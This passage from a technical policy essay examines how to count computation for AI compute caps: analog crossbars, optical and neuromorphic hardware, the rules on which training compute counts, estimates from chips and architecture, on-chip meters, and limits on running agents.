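A crossbar is a grid of wires with a resistor at every crossing. It multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights. An engineer sets each resistor's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, in proportion to one weight. Converters then turn the digital inputs into voltages and apply one to each row. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is the voltage times the conductance, so each crossing performs a multiplication. The currents from each column's crossings add up in a shared wire. A second set of converters measures each column's total and turns it into a digital number.

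Suppose the two rows of a small crossbar carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the conductances in the first column are 3 and 5 microsiemens. The column's current is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1 microamperes. A second column with conductances of 1 and 4 microsiemens produces 0.6 microamperes at the same moment. Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight with two resistors and subtract one current from the other.

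Engineers normally count an n × n crossbar as performing about 2n² equivalent operations, meaning the operations a digital chip would need to compute the same product by the standard method. For a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, that is about 2 million each time the currents settle. Counting each settling as a single operation, on the grounds that nothing inside it happens in sequence, would give the same count to a grid with ten times as many rows and columns, even though it does a hundred times the work. Unit-cost multiplication on a RAM has the same defect.

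The equivalent count still depends on what "the same product" means. Suppose the weights and inputs have 8 bits, but each resistor can hold only 16 levels, or 4 bits. The designer can store each weight in two resistors and feed in the inputs one bit at a time, over eight rounds. Each 8-bit multiplication then takes 16 small multiplications inside resistors, so counting those would give 16 times the equivalent count.

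### Conversion and noise

The converters at the bottom of the columns limit the precision of the result. With 128 rows, inputs of 0 or 1 and weights from 0 to 15, a column's total can be any whole number from 0 to 1,920. Distinguishing all the possible totals requires an 11-bit converter. An 8-bit converter has only 256 output values, so it rounds the total to steps of about 7.5.

Noise has a similar effect because random variations in the current make neighbouring values hard to tell apart. Engineers express the combined loss of precision as a number of effective bits, meaning the precision of an ideal digital device with the same error. Averaging repeated readings reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of the number of readings, so each extra effective bit takes four times as many readings.

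Conversion also takes time and energy, which is one reason to build large crossbars. An n × n crossbar needs n input conversions and n output conversions for its 2n² equivalent operations, or one conversion for every n operations.

### Microsoft's optical computer

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, September 2025) describes a machine that multiplies with light and avoids most conversions between analog and digital. Sixteen tiny lamps represent the inputs by their brightness. Lenses spread each lamp's light across one row of a liquid-crystal panel, whose pixels dim it according to the weights. More lenses gather the light from each column onto a sensor, which adds it up. Analog electronics apply a nonlinear function and drive the lamps with the result, so the signal repeats the loop without becoming digital. Each loop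 takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine reads out the values digitally only after they have stopped changing.

The loop has no clock, so even the number of round trips is open to interpretation. The 16 × 16 weights give 512 equivalent operations per round trip. In the researchers' digital simulation of the machine, the values settle after about nine round trips, which makes 4,608 operations. But to reduce noise, they sample the output of the real machine for 6.4 microseconds, long enough for another 320 round trips. Counting those raises the total to nearly 170,000 operations for the same answer.

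Kalinin and colleagues also project that a much larger version, with 100 million weights and drawing 800 watts, would perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second at 8-bit precision. That figure matches two operations per weight, two billion times a second. Counted the same way, the machine they built performs about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per second, roughly 16 million times fewer.

The precision of those operations is hard to state in bits. The existing machine stores its weights with 9 bits, but its measured products had a mean squared error of 0.0055, or a typical error of 0.074. If the outputs range from −1 to 1, rounding them to about eight evenly spaced levels would cause the same size of error, so each output has roughly three effective bits. The repeated passes compensate for some of this error because the loop pulls the values back towards the same final state after each disturbance.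 The researchers still averaged up to 11 runs when they used the machine to fit curves.

"Equivalent" operations could also mean those a digital program needs to reach the same solution, which would give yet another total. That total would depend on the program chosen and would fall whenever someone wrote a better one. For example, the machine also solves optimisation problems, and on one benchmark problem its digital simulation found a new best solution in about 40 seconds. The commercial program Gurobi took about 54,000 seconds to match that solution.

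The machine only runs models, which the researchers train digitally, so a training cap would count that training in the usual way. A limit on running models would have to cover the machine. At the projected speed, 250 of the larger machines would reach 10^20 operations per second, the limit in Aguirre's proposal, while drawing 200 kilowatts. GPUs with the efficiency that Kalinin and colleagues quote would draw about 22 megawatts for the same speed. If each pass through all the weights counted as one operation, the 250 machines would count as performing only 5 × 10^11 operations per second. A cap should therefore use the 2n² count, even though it counts noisy operations the same as exact ones.

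### Size, energy and precision as resources

Equivalent operations make sense for a machine designed to multiply matrices. Other analog devices may have no obvious digital method to compare with, so theorists have looked for physical quantities to count instead. In *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986), Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson proposed counting a device's size, mass, stored energy and running time, along with the largest value reached by any physical variable, such as a speed or a force. They also gave each device a fixed precision ε and required that errors smaller than ε leave the answer unchanged.

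An analog device can need an enormous amount of time or precision for a task that a digital computer does quickly. A digital computer can compare two 100-bit numbers in about 100 steps. An analog device could represent the numbers by the masses of two particles with equal charge and release both in a uniform electric field, where the lighter one arrives first. If the travel time is proportional to the number, and the number 1 takes one nanosecond, a number near 2^100 takes about 40 trillion years. Making the time proportional to the number's logarithm shortens the wait, but the arrival times of two neighbouring numbers near 2^100 then differ by only about one part in 10^32. No other scale solves the problem, because 2^100 values separated by at least a fixed amount need an enormous range.

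Vergis and colleagues conjecture that a digital computer can simulate any finite analog computer in a number of steps polynomial in the resources the analog computer uses. This conjecture extends the invariance thesis to physical devices. They prove it for machines that follow well-behaved differential equations over a fixed period. The digital computer approximates the machine's path with short straight steps, which must be shorter where the path bends more sharply. The number of steps is therefore proportional to the path's largest second derivative, which measures the bending, and to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

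Because of the factor 1/ε, each extra bit of precision doubles the number of steps in the simulation. By this bound, an analog signal with 20 effective bits could be equivalent to about a thousand times as many digital steps as one with 10. Real devices may fall far below the bound, but a rule that ignored precision would not limit how many digital steps an analog signal could stand for.

The same paper describes a machine of gears and cams for solving 3-SAT. One of its shafts turns only if some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. If the conjecture is true and P differs from NP, the torque, the time or some other resource the machine needs must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

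### Exact weights and the effect of noise

Analog machines would be implausibly powerful if they had unlimited precision. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of neurons, about 1,000 in their main construction, whose weights can be any real numbers. In polynomial time, these networks can compute whatever polynomial-size circuits can, including circuits that no program could design. In exponential time, they can answer every yes-or-no question about strings of bits, including whether a given program halts.

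A single irrational weight can let a neural network compute things a Turing machine cannot, because the weight's infinitely many digits can describe a separate circuit for every input length. The network reads off the circuit it needs and runs it. If all the weights are rational, the network can compute only what a Turing machine can, and the step counts of the network and the Turing machine differ by at most a polynomial factor.

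Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a network running for T steps gives the same answers if it keeps only about c × T bits of each number, where c is a constant for that network. The extra computing power comes from steps that handle longer and longer numbers, as on the unit-cost RAM, so limiting their length removes it.

Beggs, Costa and colleagues argue for a stricter upper limit on what analog-digital systems can do in polynomial time. They treat the analog part as a physical process that a digital computer queries. In the complexity class they propose, the extra information available to the computer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is about as much as a polynomial-time experiment can provide if each additional bit doubles the measurement time.

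Noise reduces the power of these networks much further. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that with any ordinary kind of analog noise, however slight, such a network can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't recognise palindromes of every length. Noise limits the network in the same way because it makes nearby states indistinguishable, leaving only finitely many that can be told apart. The result holds even if the weights are exact and the running time is unlimited, and it covers networks of spiking neurons.

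This does not make noisy analog machines weak in practice. A digital chip with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, though with an enormous number of states. The theorem rules out answers to uncomputable questions, but it sets no practical limit on how much useful work a machine does per second, which is what a cap concerns.

### Measuring time by the length of a curve

Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) explain in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* that running time is a poor measure of analog work. They use a model that Claude Shannon introduced in 1941, in which a machine's variables change continuously according to equations built from additions and multiplications. Adding one variable, z, can speed up any such machine exponentially. This variable starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value, and the rates of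 change of all the other variables are multiplied by z. After t seconds, the new machine has gone through about e^t seconds of the old one's behaviour, so in a minute it goes through about 10^26 seconds. A different extra variable can fit an infinite running time into a finite one.

Bournez and colleagues solve this by measuring the length of the curve that all the variables trace together. Going faster doesn't shorten the curve, and in the example z alone has to travel from 1 to about 10^26. They prove that the yes-or-no problems these machines can solve with a curve of polynomial length are exactly the problems in P.

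A regulator could not use this length directly in a cap. Its numerical value is a thousand times as large in millivolts as in volts, and the theorem allows it to differ polynomially from digital step counts. Dividing the length by the smallest change distinguishable from noise would remove the units, but the result would again depend on precision, as in the bound of Vergis and colleagues.

### Spikes and synaptic operations

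Many neuromorphic chips communicate by spikes, which are brief, identical pulses. A typical spiking neuron keeps a running total called its potential. When a spike arrives through a connection, or synapse, the neuron adds that connection's weight to the total. Between spikes, the total gradually leaks away. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and resets the total. With a threshold of 10, for example, simultaneous spikes through connections with weights of 4 and 7 make the neuron fire, while either one alone does not.

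The usual unit of work is the synaptic operation, the processing of one signal at one connection. A spike is either present or absent, so processing one takes an addition but no multiplication. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits*, a 2019 comparison of chip designs, notes that publications on prototype chips mostly give the energy per synaptic event.

Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroBench*, set out common rules for counting synaptic operations, so that researchers can compare spiking networks with conventional ones. The rules give three counts:

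- The dense count includes every connection each time the network runs, even if the signal or the weight is zero.
- Effective multiply-accumulates leave out the zeros and cover signals that can take many values, as in a conventional network.
- Effective accumulates also leave out the zeros but cover signals that are only 0 or 1, such as spikes.

Suppose a spiking neuron has 100 outgoing connections, ten of which have a weight of zero. If it fires in a time step, the dense count is 100 and there are 90 effective accumulates. If it doesn't fire, the dense count is still 100, but there are no effective accumulates.

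The table shows two of the tests. In the first, the networks recognise spoken words. In the second, they predict monkeys' finger movements from recordings of brain activity. The score for the second test measures how closely the predictions fit the movements, with 1 as a perfect fit.

| Test and network | Score | Runs per second of data | Dense count per run | Effective count per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
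| Words, conventional | 97.1% | 1 | 25.9 million | 7.85 million multiply-accumulates |
| Words, spiking | 93.5% | 200 | 3.39 million | 365,000 accumulates |
| Movement, conventional | 0.593 | 250 | 4,704 | 3,836 multiply-accumulates |
| Movement, spiking | 0.593 | 250 | 4,900 | 276 accumulates |

On the movement test, the spiking network matches the conventional one with 276 additions instead of 7,672 operations, counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. On the word test, the spiking network also needs fewer operations per run, but it has to run 200 times for each second of sound. Its total is 73 million additions, more than four times the conventional network's 15.7 million operations. A count per run is therefore misleading unless the number of runs is also reported.

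Yik and colleagues distinguish static metrics, which depend only on the model, from workload metrics, which require running the model on data. The effective counts are workload metrics because the input determines which neurons fire. The average share of zero signals does not reliably predict these counts. In a conventional network for detecting cars and pedestrians, 63 per cent of the neurons' outputs were zero, but the effective count was 87 per cent of the dense count. One reason is that the network rescales the outputs before multiplying them by the next weights, which turns zeros into nonzero values.

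A developer can't know the effective count before a run, and an outsider can't check it afterwards without the data or a trustworthy log. The dense count is known in advance and is a safe upper bound, but it is 18 times too high for the spiking network in the movement test. A chip could count spikes as they occur and stop at the cap, but the developer would then risk losing an expensive run because the neurons fired more often than expected.

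The NeuroBench rules would also need changes before a cap could use them. They assume digital hardware that works in time steps and don't yet define a count for analog hardware. They also don't count data preparation or the updates inside each neuron, such as the leak and the reset. Under a cap, a developer could design neurons with complex internal updates and do much of the calculation there without adding to the count.

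The number of synaptic operations is also an incomplete measure of energy use. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) describes an extension of NeuroBench that also counts memory accesses. It assumes three reads and one write for each multiply-accumulate, and two reads and one write for each accumulate. On these assumptions, replacing a multiply-accumulate with an accumulate eliminates the multiplication but only a quarter of the memory accesses.

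### Counting bits of information

Hawkins and Vuduc (2025), in *Back to Bits*, propose a unit that could eventually cover digital, analog and other hardware. They treat a calculation as a communication channel and measure how much information its output carries about its input. The measure is Shannon's mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is the input and Y is the output. The entropy of the output, H(Y), is the uncertainty about the output before the input is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. It is zero for an exact digital calculation and greater than zero for a noisy calculation.

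An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the inputs are two fair coin tosses, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, and its entropy is 0.25 × log₂ 4 + 0.75 × log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits. This entropy is the measure of the work the gate does per use. If one input is always 0, the output is always 0, so the gate does no work by this measure. The gate does the most work, 1 bit per use, when its output is 1 half the time. Hawkins and Vuduc call this maximum the compute-channel capacity. It depends only on the hardware, like a chip's peak speed.

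Now suppose noise flips the gate's output 5 per cent of the time. Someone who knows both inputs is still uncertain about the output by 0.29 bits, and subtracting this lowers the results:

| Inputs | Exact gate, bits per use | Gate with 5% flips, bits per use |
|---|---|---|
| Two fair coin tosses | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| One input always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs that maximise the result | 1 | 0.71 |

This measure is attractive for a cap because it would automatically count a noisy analog device as less than an exact digital one, without a separate table of weights for different kinds of hardware. It would also count multiplying by a known zero as less than multiplying by an unpredictable number. Hawkins and Vuduc discuss noise, but they work out the theory only for exact digital hardware and leave the extension to future work.

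The mutual information depends on the data, as the number of spikes does, but it is harder to measure than spikes, which a counter can add up, because an inspector would need to know how often each combination of inputs occurs. A rule could count the capacity instead. Hawkins and Vuduc approximate the capacity by the smaller of the total input bits and total output bits, and note that this is close to the bit-weighted measure in American export controls. A cap based on it would therefore also favour narrow number formats.

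The approximation can be rough. Two 2-bit numbers contain 4 bits in total but have only seven possible products (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9), so a multiplier for them has a capacity of log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. An adder for the same numbers has seven possible sums and the same capacity, although it needs less circuitry.

A more serious difficulty is deciding where one calculation ends and the next begins. A 1,000 × 1,000 crossbar with 8-bit outputs can deliver at most 8,000 bits of information per use. A digital chip can compute the same result with a million separate 8-bit multiplications, which produce up to 16 bits each, or 16 million bits in total. That is 2,000 times the crossbar's maximum, before counting any additions. If a search through all 2^128 keys of a cipher counts as one calculation, its output is a single key of at most 128 bits. To cap computation in bits of information, a regulator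 would first have to define the individual operations whose bits are added up.

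## Which computations are charged to a cap, and how accurately can they be measured?

Besides the main training run, developers of a large model usually run trials, generate training data with other models and train models to grade answers. A cap needs a rule for which of this computation counts toward the finished model's total.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by an AI. The developer keeps this data private and generates it with its own unreleased "teacher" model, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Depending on which of these operations the rule counts, the new model's total ranges from 6 × 10^25 to 15 × 10^25.

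### Which rule gives which total

The European Commission's guidelines generally count compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But the guidelines leave out the compute used to train a teacher for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one.

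Erben and colleagues would also leave out the synthetic data, because the developer could reuse it to train other models. That brings the total to 6 × 10^25. They would still count "soft labels", the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible answer, because they treat these as part of the student model's training. If the private data consisted of soft labels made for this model, the total would be 7 × 10^25. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

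The study also lets developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The soft labels account for 14 per cent, so the developer could probably report 6 × 10^25 in either case. Under a cap, that allowance could leave unreported computation equal to up to a quarter of the reported amount.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, mentions neither synthetic data nor teachers. It defines a model as a system whose parts the developer has at least partly trained together. The teacher is a separate model by that definition, so the natural reading of the brief gives a count of 6 × 10^25.

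The widest rule is Aguirre's, in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human. He defines a "compute causal graph", which contains every digital computation whose result could have changed the model's output. If one of those computations used the output of another AI model, the graph also includes the computation behind that model, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change. The graph includes the teacher's training, so the total is 15 × 10^25.

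| Rule | Private synthetic data | Training the teacher | Failed experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out | 6 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | Left out, except soft labels | Left out | Left out | 6 or 7 × 10^25 |
| European Commission | Counted | Left out | Left out if only humans learn from them | 7 × 10^25 |
| Keep the Future Human | Counted | Counted | Left out if a human discards them | 15 × 10^25 |

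Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles for this kind of accounting, partly to stop developers from gaming the count. Moving work into a private teacher is an obvious way to game it, so their reasoning also supports a count of 15 × 10^25.

Under a cap of 10^26, the model would be legal if its total were 6 or 7 × 10^25 and illegal if it were 15 × 10^25. All the totals exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25, so the choice of rule doesn't matter there for this model, but it could for a smaller one. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

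### Should a model inherit its teacher's training?

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives an early example of how much a student model can gain from its teacher. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with only 3 per cent of BERT's training compute. If a cap counted BERT's training compute towards DistilBERT's total, that total would be about 34 times as large.

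A cap on every training run, whether or not the model is released, would apply to the teacher as well as the student. But a developer could still train a long chain of models, each just under the limit and each learning from the one before. Under the Commission's rule, the tenth model's total would include its own training and data but not the training of the earlier models. Aguirre's rule would count that earlier training too, so even the second model would exceed the cap.

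A teacher model's training compute is harder to count when another company owns the model. Microsoft trained phi-4 on synthetic data generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates the compute used to generate that data at about 25 per cent of phi-4's pre-training compute. OpenAI has not published the compute used to train GPT-4o, so an outsider could not calculate phi-4's total under Aguirre's rule.

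The public web creates a similar problem on a much larger scale because it now contains a lot of AI-written text. Read literally, Aguirre's definition includes in a new model's total all the computation used to train every AI whose unedited text is in its training data. The Commission avoids this by excluding publicly accessible synthetic data, which developers may be unable to distinguish from other public data. However, its guidelines don't limit the exclusion to data that other people generated, so the developer in the example could apparently lower the total from 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 just by publishing the dataset. A cap should exempt only public data that the developer did not help generate.

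Charging the teacher to every student also means that adding up the students' totals counts the teacher repeatedly. If one teacher trained ten students like the one in the example, each with its own synthetic data, the chips would have done 7.8 × 10^26 operations in all, but the students' totals under Aguirre's rule would add up to 15 × 10^26. The rule is therefore fine for a limit on each model but not for a limit on a company or a country.

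### Self-play, merged models and reward models

Some training methods use most of their computation outside the updates to the model's parameters. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the parameter updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Erben and colleagues include the games in their count because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

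Erben and colleagues are more lenient with models assembled from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines them as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, for a total of 10^25, though they admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The European Commission counts the training of all the weights that go into the combination, for a total of 10^26.

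The Commission's guidelines also exclude the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Reward models can greatly improve a model's performance. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Failed experiments and safety work

All four rules leave out at least some failed experiments. Both Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum exclude discarded versions of a model in general. The Commission excludes work that improves a model only through what humans learn from it, and Aguirre excludes trials that a human chose to discard.

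Whether a human or a program chooses among training runs can affect which runs count. Suppose a program starts 20 versions of a model, spends 10^24 operations on each and continues only the best. All 20 are in Aguirre's causal graph, because a different result in any of them could have changed which version the program continued. They would probably count under the Commission's rule too, since the lessons did not pass through a human. The total for this stage is 2 × 10^25 operations, compared with 10^24 if the discarded versions don't count. If AI agents design and select a developer's experiments, this stage could become a large part of the overall total.

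A cap should not exempt failed runs altogether, because nobody knows a run has failed until it is over. A developer could exceed the limit and then call the result an experiment. Applying the cap separately to each run, successful or not, prevents this without counting every failed run toward the final model's total.

If safety testing used up part of a model's allowance, developers would have a reason to test less. The Commission therefore excludes purely diagnostic work such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Casper and colleagues also want accounting rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risks.

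Erben and colleagues oppose exempting the computation used to train a model to behave safely, because the same techniques often make a model more capable and nobody can reliably separate the two effects. For example, training on human feedback can teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. I think only the tests should be exempt, as long as their results don't automatically feed back into training.

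### Estimating operations from chips

Once the scope is settled, a developer can estimate the total from the model's architecture, usually as 6 × parameters × tokens, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak rate × utilisation

The European Commission's guidelines give worked examples for eight unnamed models, labelled A to H. Six of the examples use the architecture formula. Model G, for instance, has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. Every pass counts, so it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations.

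The other two use the hardware formula. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The guidelines assume a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 operations. This is just above the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model, and the total would fall below it if the real utilisation was under about 46 per cent. The guidelines don't apply both methods to any one model, so their examples can't show how closely the methods agree.

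The two totals given earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from the detailed calculation, both come from the architecture. Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. Multiplying these by the H100's FP16 peak gives a hardware-based estimate of 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25, so all the estimates are within about 25 per cent of one another.

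An inspector who knew only the chip-hours would estimate the total much less accurately. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training at between 20 and 60 per cent, so the Llama total could be from 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version of the hardware method that leaves out utilisation and multiplies chip-days by peak speed. For Llama this gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. The brief suggests hardware-based methods for initial assessments, and an overestimate does no harm there if a more careful calculation follows.

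### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI in which the methods agreed within a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. The average difference exceeds the 30 per cent margin of error that the Commission allows, although that margin applies to the developer's best estimate by any method.

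Close agreement between the two methods can also be misleading. Developers often report "model FLOP utilisation", which compares the number of tokens the chips process per second with the most they could process at peak speed. They calculate it by multiplying tokens per second by about 6 × parameters and dividing by the peak rate. The hardware formula then multiplies this figure by the peak rate and the running time, which leaves 6 × parameters × tokens. The two methods therefore agree automatically, and an inspector learns nothing from comparing them. An independent check needs a utilisation figure measured by the chips themselves.

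Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for two estimates, one from the architecture and one from the hardware, and combining them, using the geometric mean in the main text and the harmonic mean in the annex. Either average would be risky for a cap, because a developer could get under the cap by understating only one estimate. For example, if a developer estimates 8 × 10^25 from the architecture and 1.2 × 10^26 from the hardware, the geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^25, just under a cap of 10^26. A cap should use the higher estimate unless the developer can explain the gap.

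A developer has to allow for the possibility that its estimate is too low. If the true total can be up to 30 per cent higher than the estimate, a developer that wants to be sure of staying within a cap of 10^26 has to stop at an estimated 7.7 × 10^25 or measure more precisely.

### Counters, chip-hours and power readings

Hardware counters come closest to a direct count of operations. They are small registers inside a chip that count events such as completed matrix instructions. Anyone who knows how many operations each instruction performs can convert the total into operations. The result is the executed count, which includes recomputation and any other repeated work.

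The "GPU utilisation" that standard monitoring tools display is usually the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so a chip that spends nearly all its time waiting for memory can show 100 per cent. Software profilers usually estimate computation from the model's structure instead of counting the operations the chip performs. Epoch AI found that these estimates can be very inaccurate, partly because they omit operations that the profilers' developers did not implement.

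Chip-hours measure how long a developer had the use of the chips. Cloud companies already record this for billing, so an inspector may not need to rely on the developer. Multiplying chip-hours by the chip's peak rate gives an upper limit on the number of operations. For example, 10^26 operations in FP8 take about 14 million H100-hours at full speed, so a developer with fewer hours can't have done that many in FP8 or any wider format. The actual number may be much lower than the limit, because a developer who achieved 40 per cent utilisation could do only 4 × 10^25 operations in those 14 million hours.

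The records can also be incomplete. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer could split the work between several cloud companies, and that around 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where European regulators may have no power to demand the data.

An inspector can use power readings to estimate chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, the Llama run would have used about 21.6 GWh. But a meter for the whole building also counts the energy used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors, and idle chips draw power too. The energy per operation also depends on the number format. Power readings are therefore more useful for exposing a false claim about chip-hours than for counting operations. The AI Act already requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models.

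Even accurate records can be hard to use when chips constantly leave and rejoin a run. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They suggest letting developers submit averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip.

### Meters on the chip

A meter built into the chip could sign its readings cryptographically, so that the developer could not alter them unnoticed. It could also enforce a limit. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that the chips in any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second (about 1,000 H100s) should regularly need permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The chips would send the governor their readings and requests to do more computation. When the allowance ran out, the governor could deny further requests, and the run would stop.

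A signed count still doesn't show which model the operations were for. A 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit addresses this by having chips occasionally save a record of the model's weights during training. The developer would give inspectors a full account of the training run, and the inspectors could repeat short pieces of the run to check that the training described leads from one saved record to the next. The scheme also involves tracking chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that nobody inspects.

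Aguirre thinks that software and firmware updates to existing chips could meet many of his requirements, but that a robust system needs new hardware. In 2025 Erben and colleagues judged that the technology for a comprehensive system like Shavit's was not yet available. None of the European, Californian or New York laws described earlier requires a meter on the chip.

Meters work best when a cap covers everything a cluster does, because an inspector only has to add up the readings. If the cap excludes evaluations, reward models or failed experiments, someone has to label every hour of chip time, and the developer has a reason to label counted work as excluded. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding specific techniques, partly because hardware measurements can't separate them. The Commission's guidelines nevertheless list six kinds of compute that developers don't have to count.

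### Limits on running models

A cap on running models can limit operations per second or operations per output. A per-second limit is easier to check, because an inspector can count the chips and multiply by their peak speed without knowing their utilisation or what they are doing.

Deciding which chips to count together is difficult. Aguirre's limit is 10^20 operations per second, and he suggests approximating the rate by the speed of the cluster that runs the model. A company that serves millions of unconnected users from one large cluster could exceed the limit, even if each conversation uses a tiny share of it. Another company could run cooperating agents on three clusters of 50,000 H100s each and stay below the limit on every cluster. Under Aguirre's causal graph, the agents would count as one system if they exchanged messages that affected their output, but an inspector would have to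 trace those messages.

A regulator that limits computation per output has to define an output. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer that takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 10^16 operations. If the limit applied to each reply separately, a user could split a long task into many replies to stay under it. Aguirre prevents this by counting everything that an output depends on, so the total for the tenth reply includes the operations used for the first nine. But the total then never falls, and an agent that works on one task for long enough will reach any fixed limit.

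His "output compute" also includes the training of every model involved, which takes far more computation than a single answer. He therefore defines the running rate by how much output compute changes from one output to the next. This works while the agent keeps using the same model. But if the agent calls a second model, trained with 10^25 operations, and replies ten seconds later, output compute rises by 10^25 operations. Taken literally, the definition then gives a rate of 10^24 operations per second, ten thousand times his limit. The definition also describes the rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time taken. A regulator should adopt that wording and count only new computation.

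### Agents that call other models and tools

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often by calling other programs. Suppose the model in the last example uses 10^16 operations and hands parts of the task to 20 copies of itself, each of which uses another 10^16. The total is 2.1 × 10^17, so a count that covered only the first model would miss 95 per cent of the operations.

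Ordinary tools can add even more computation. If the agent runs a physics simulation for an hour on one H100 at 30 per cent utilisation, the simulation takes about 10^18 operations, five times as many as all 21 copies of the model combined. Aguirre's definition includes such computations. Training thresholds don't, although Epoch AI points out that tools can make a model much more capable without additional training. Its example is Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude model to coding tools and outside databases.

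When an agent calls a model on another company's servers, the caller sees the reply and the bill but not the number of operations. The other company would have to send a count with each reply. It might object because the count would reveal the size of its model. For example, 10^16 operations for 50,000 tokens implies about 100 billion active parameters. The company could instead round the count up to the next power of ten, which would hide the model's exact size but could overstate the work by almost a factor of ten.

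The caller and the other company would also both include the count for each call in their totals. That is correct for a limit per output, since both companies' outputs depend on the work. For a limit on the combined rate of all data centres, only the company that runs the chips should count it.

### Measurement error and definitions

In the private-teacher example, the choice of scope changes the total by a factor of 2.5. The two estimation methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, and a careful developer should do better than that.

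An error of 30 per cent either way is too small to move either total across a cap of 10^26. The Commission's total of 7 × 10^25 would have a range of 4.9 to 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the cap and therefore legal. Aguirre's total of 15 × 10^25 would have a range of 10.5 to 19.5 × 10^25, all of which exceeds the cap. At this accuracy, whether the total is legal depends only on which counting rule is used.

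With an error of a factor of two, the ranges are 3.5 × 10^25 to 14 × 10^25 and 7.5 × 10^25 to 30 × 10^25. Both include the cap, so an inspector could not determine under either rule whether it was exceeded.

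## How can a cap be written so that a proof can rely on it?

A proof about a capped AI system needs an exact statement of the cap. Call everything a system does from start to finish, on one set of inputs, a run, and list its operations as o₁, o₂, and so on up to oₙ. A charging rule c gives each operation a cost. The system obeys a cap of B if, on every possible run,

c(o₁) + c(o₂) + … + c(oₙ) ≤ B

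A cap must hold for every run, so a bound on the average is too weak. For example, a program that tosses a coin until it gets heads needs two tosses on average, but a single run can exceed any fixed number. *An Iris for Expected Cost Analysis* (2024) develops a method for proving bounds on average resource use, which helps in comparing algorithms but can't show that every run stays under a cap.

A developer can prove before a run that the program stays within B, or attach a meter that stops the program before any operation that would exceed B. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program's computation is bounded at all, since such a method would solve the halting problem. A meter avoids this difficulty because the proof only has to cover the meter. Advance proofs are still useful, though, because a developer paying for a long run wants to know beforehand that the meter won't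 stop it.

### Charging a program line by line

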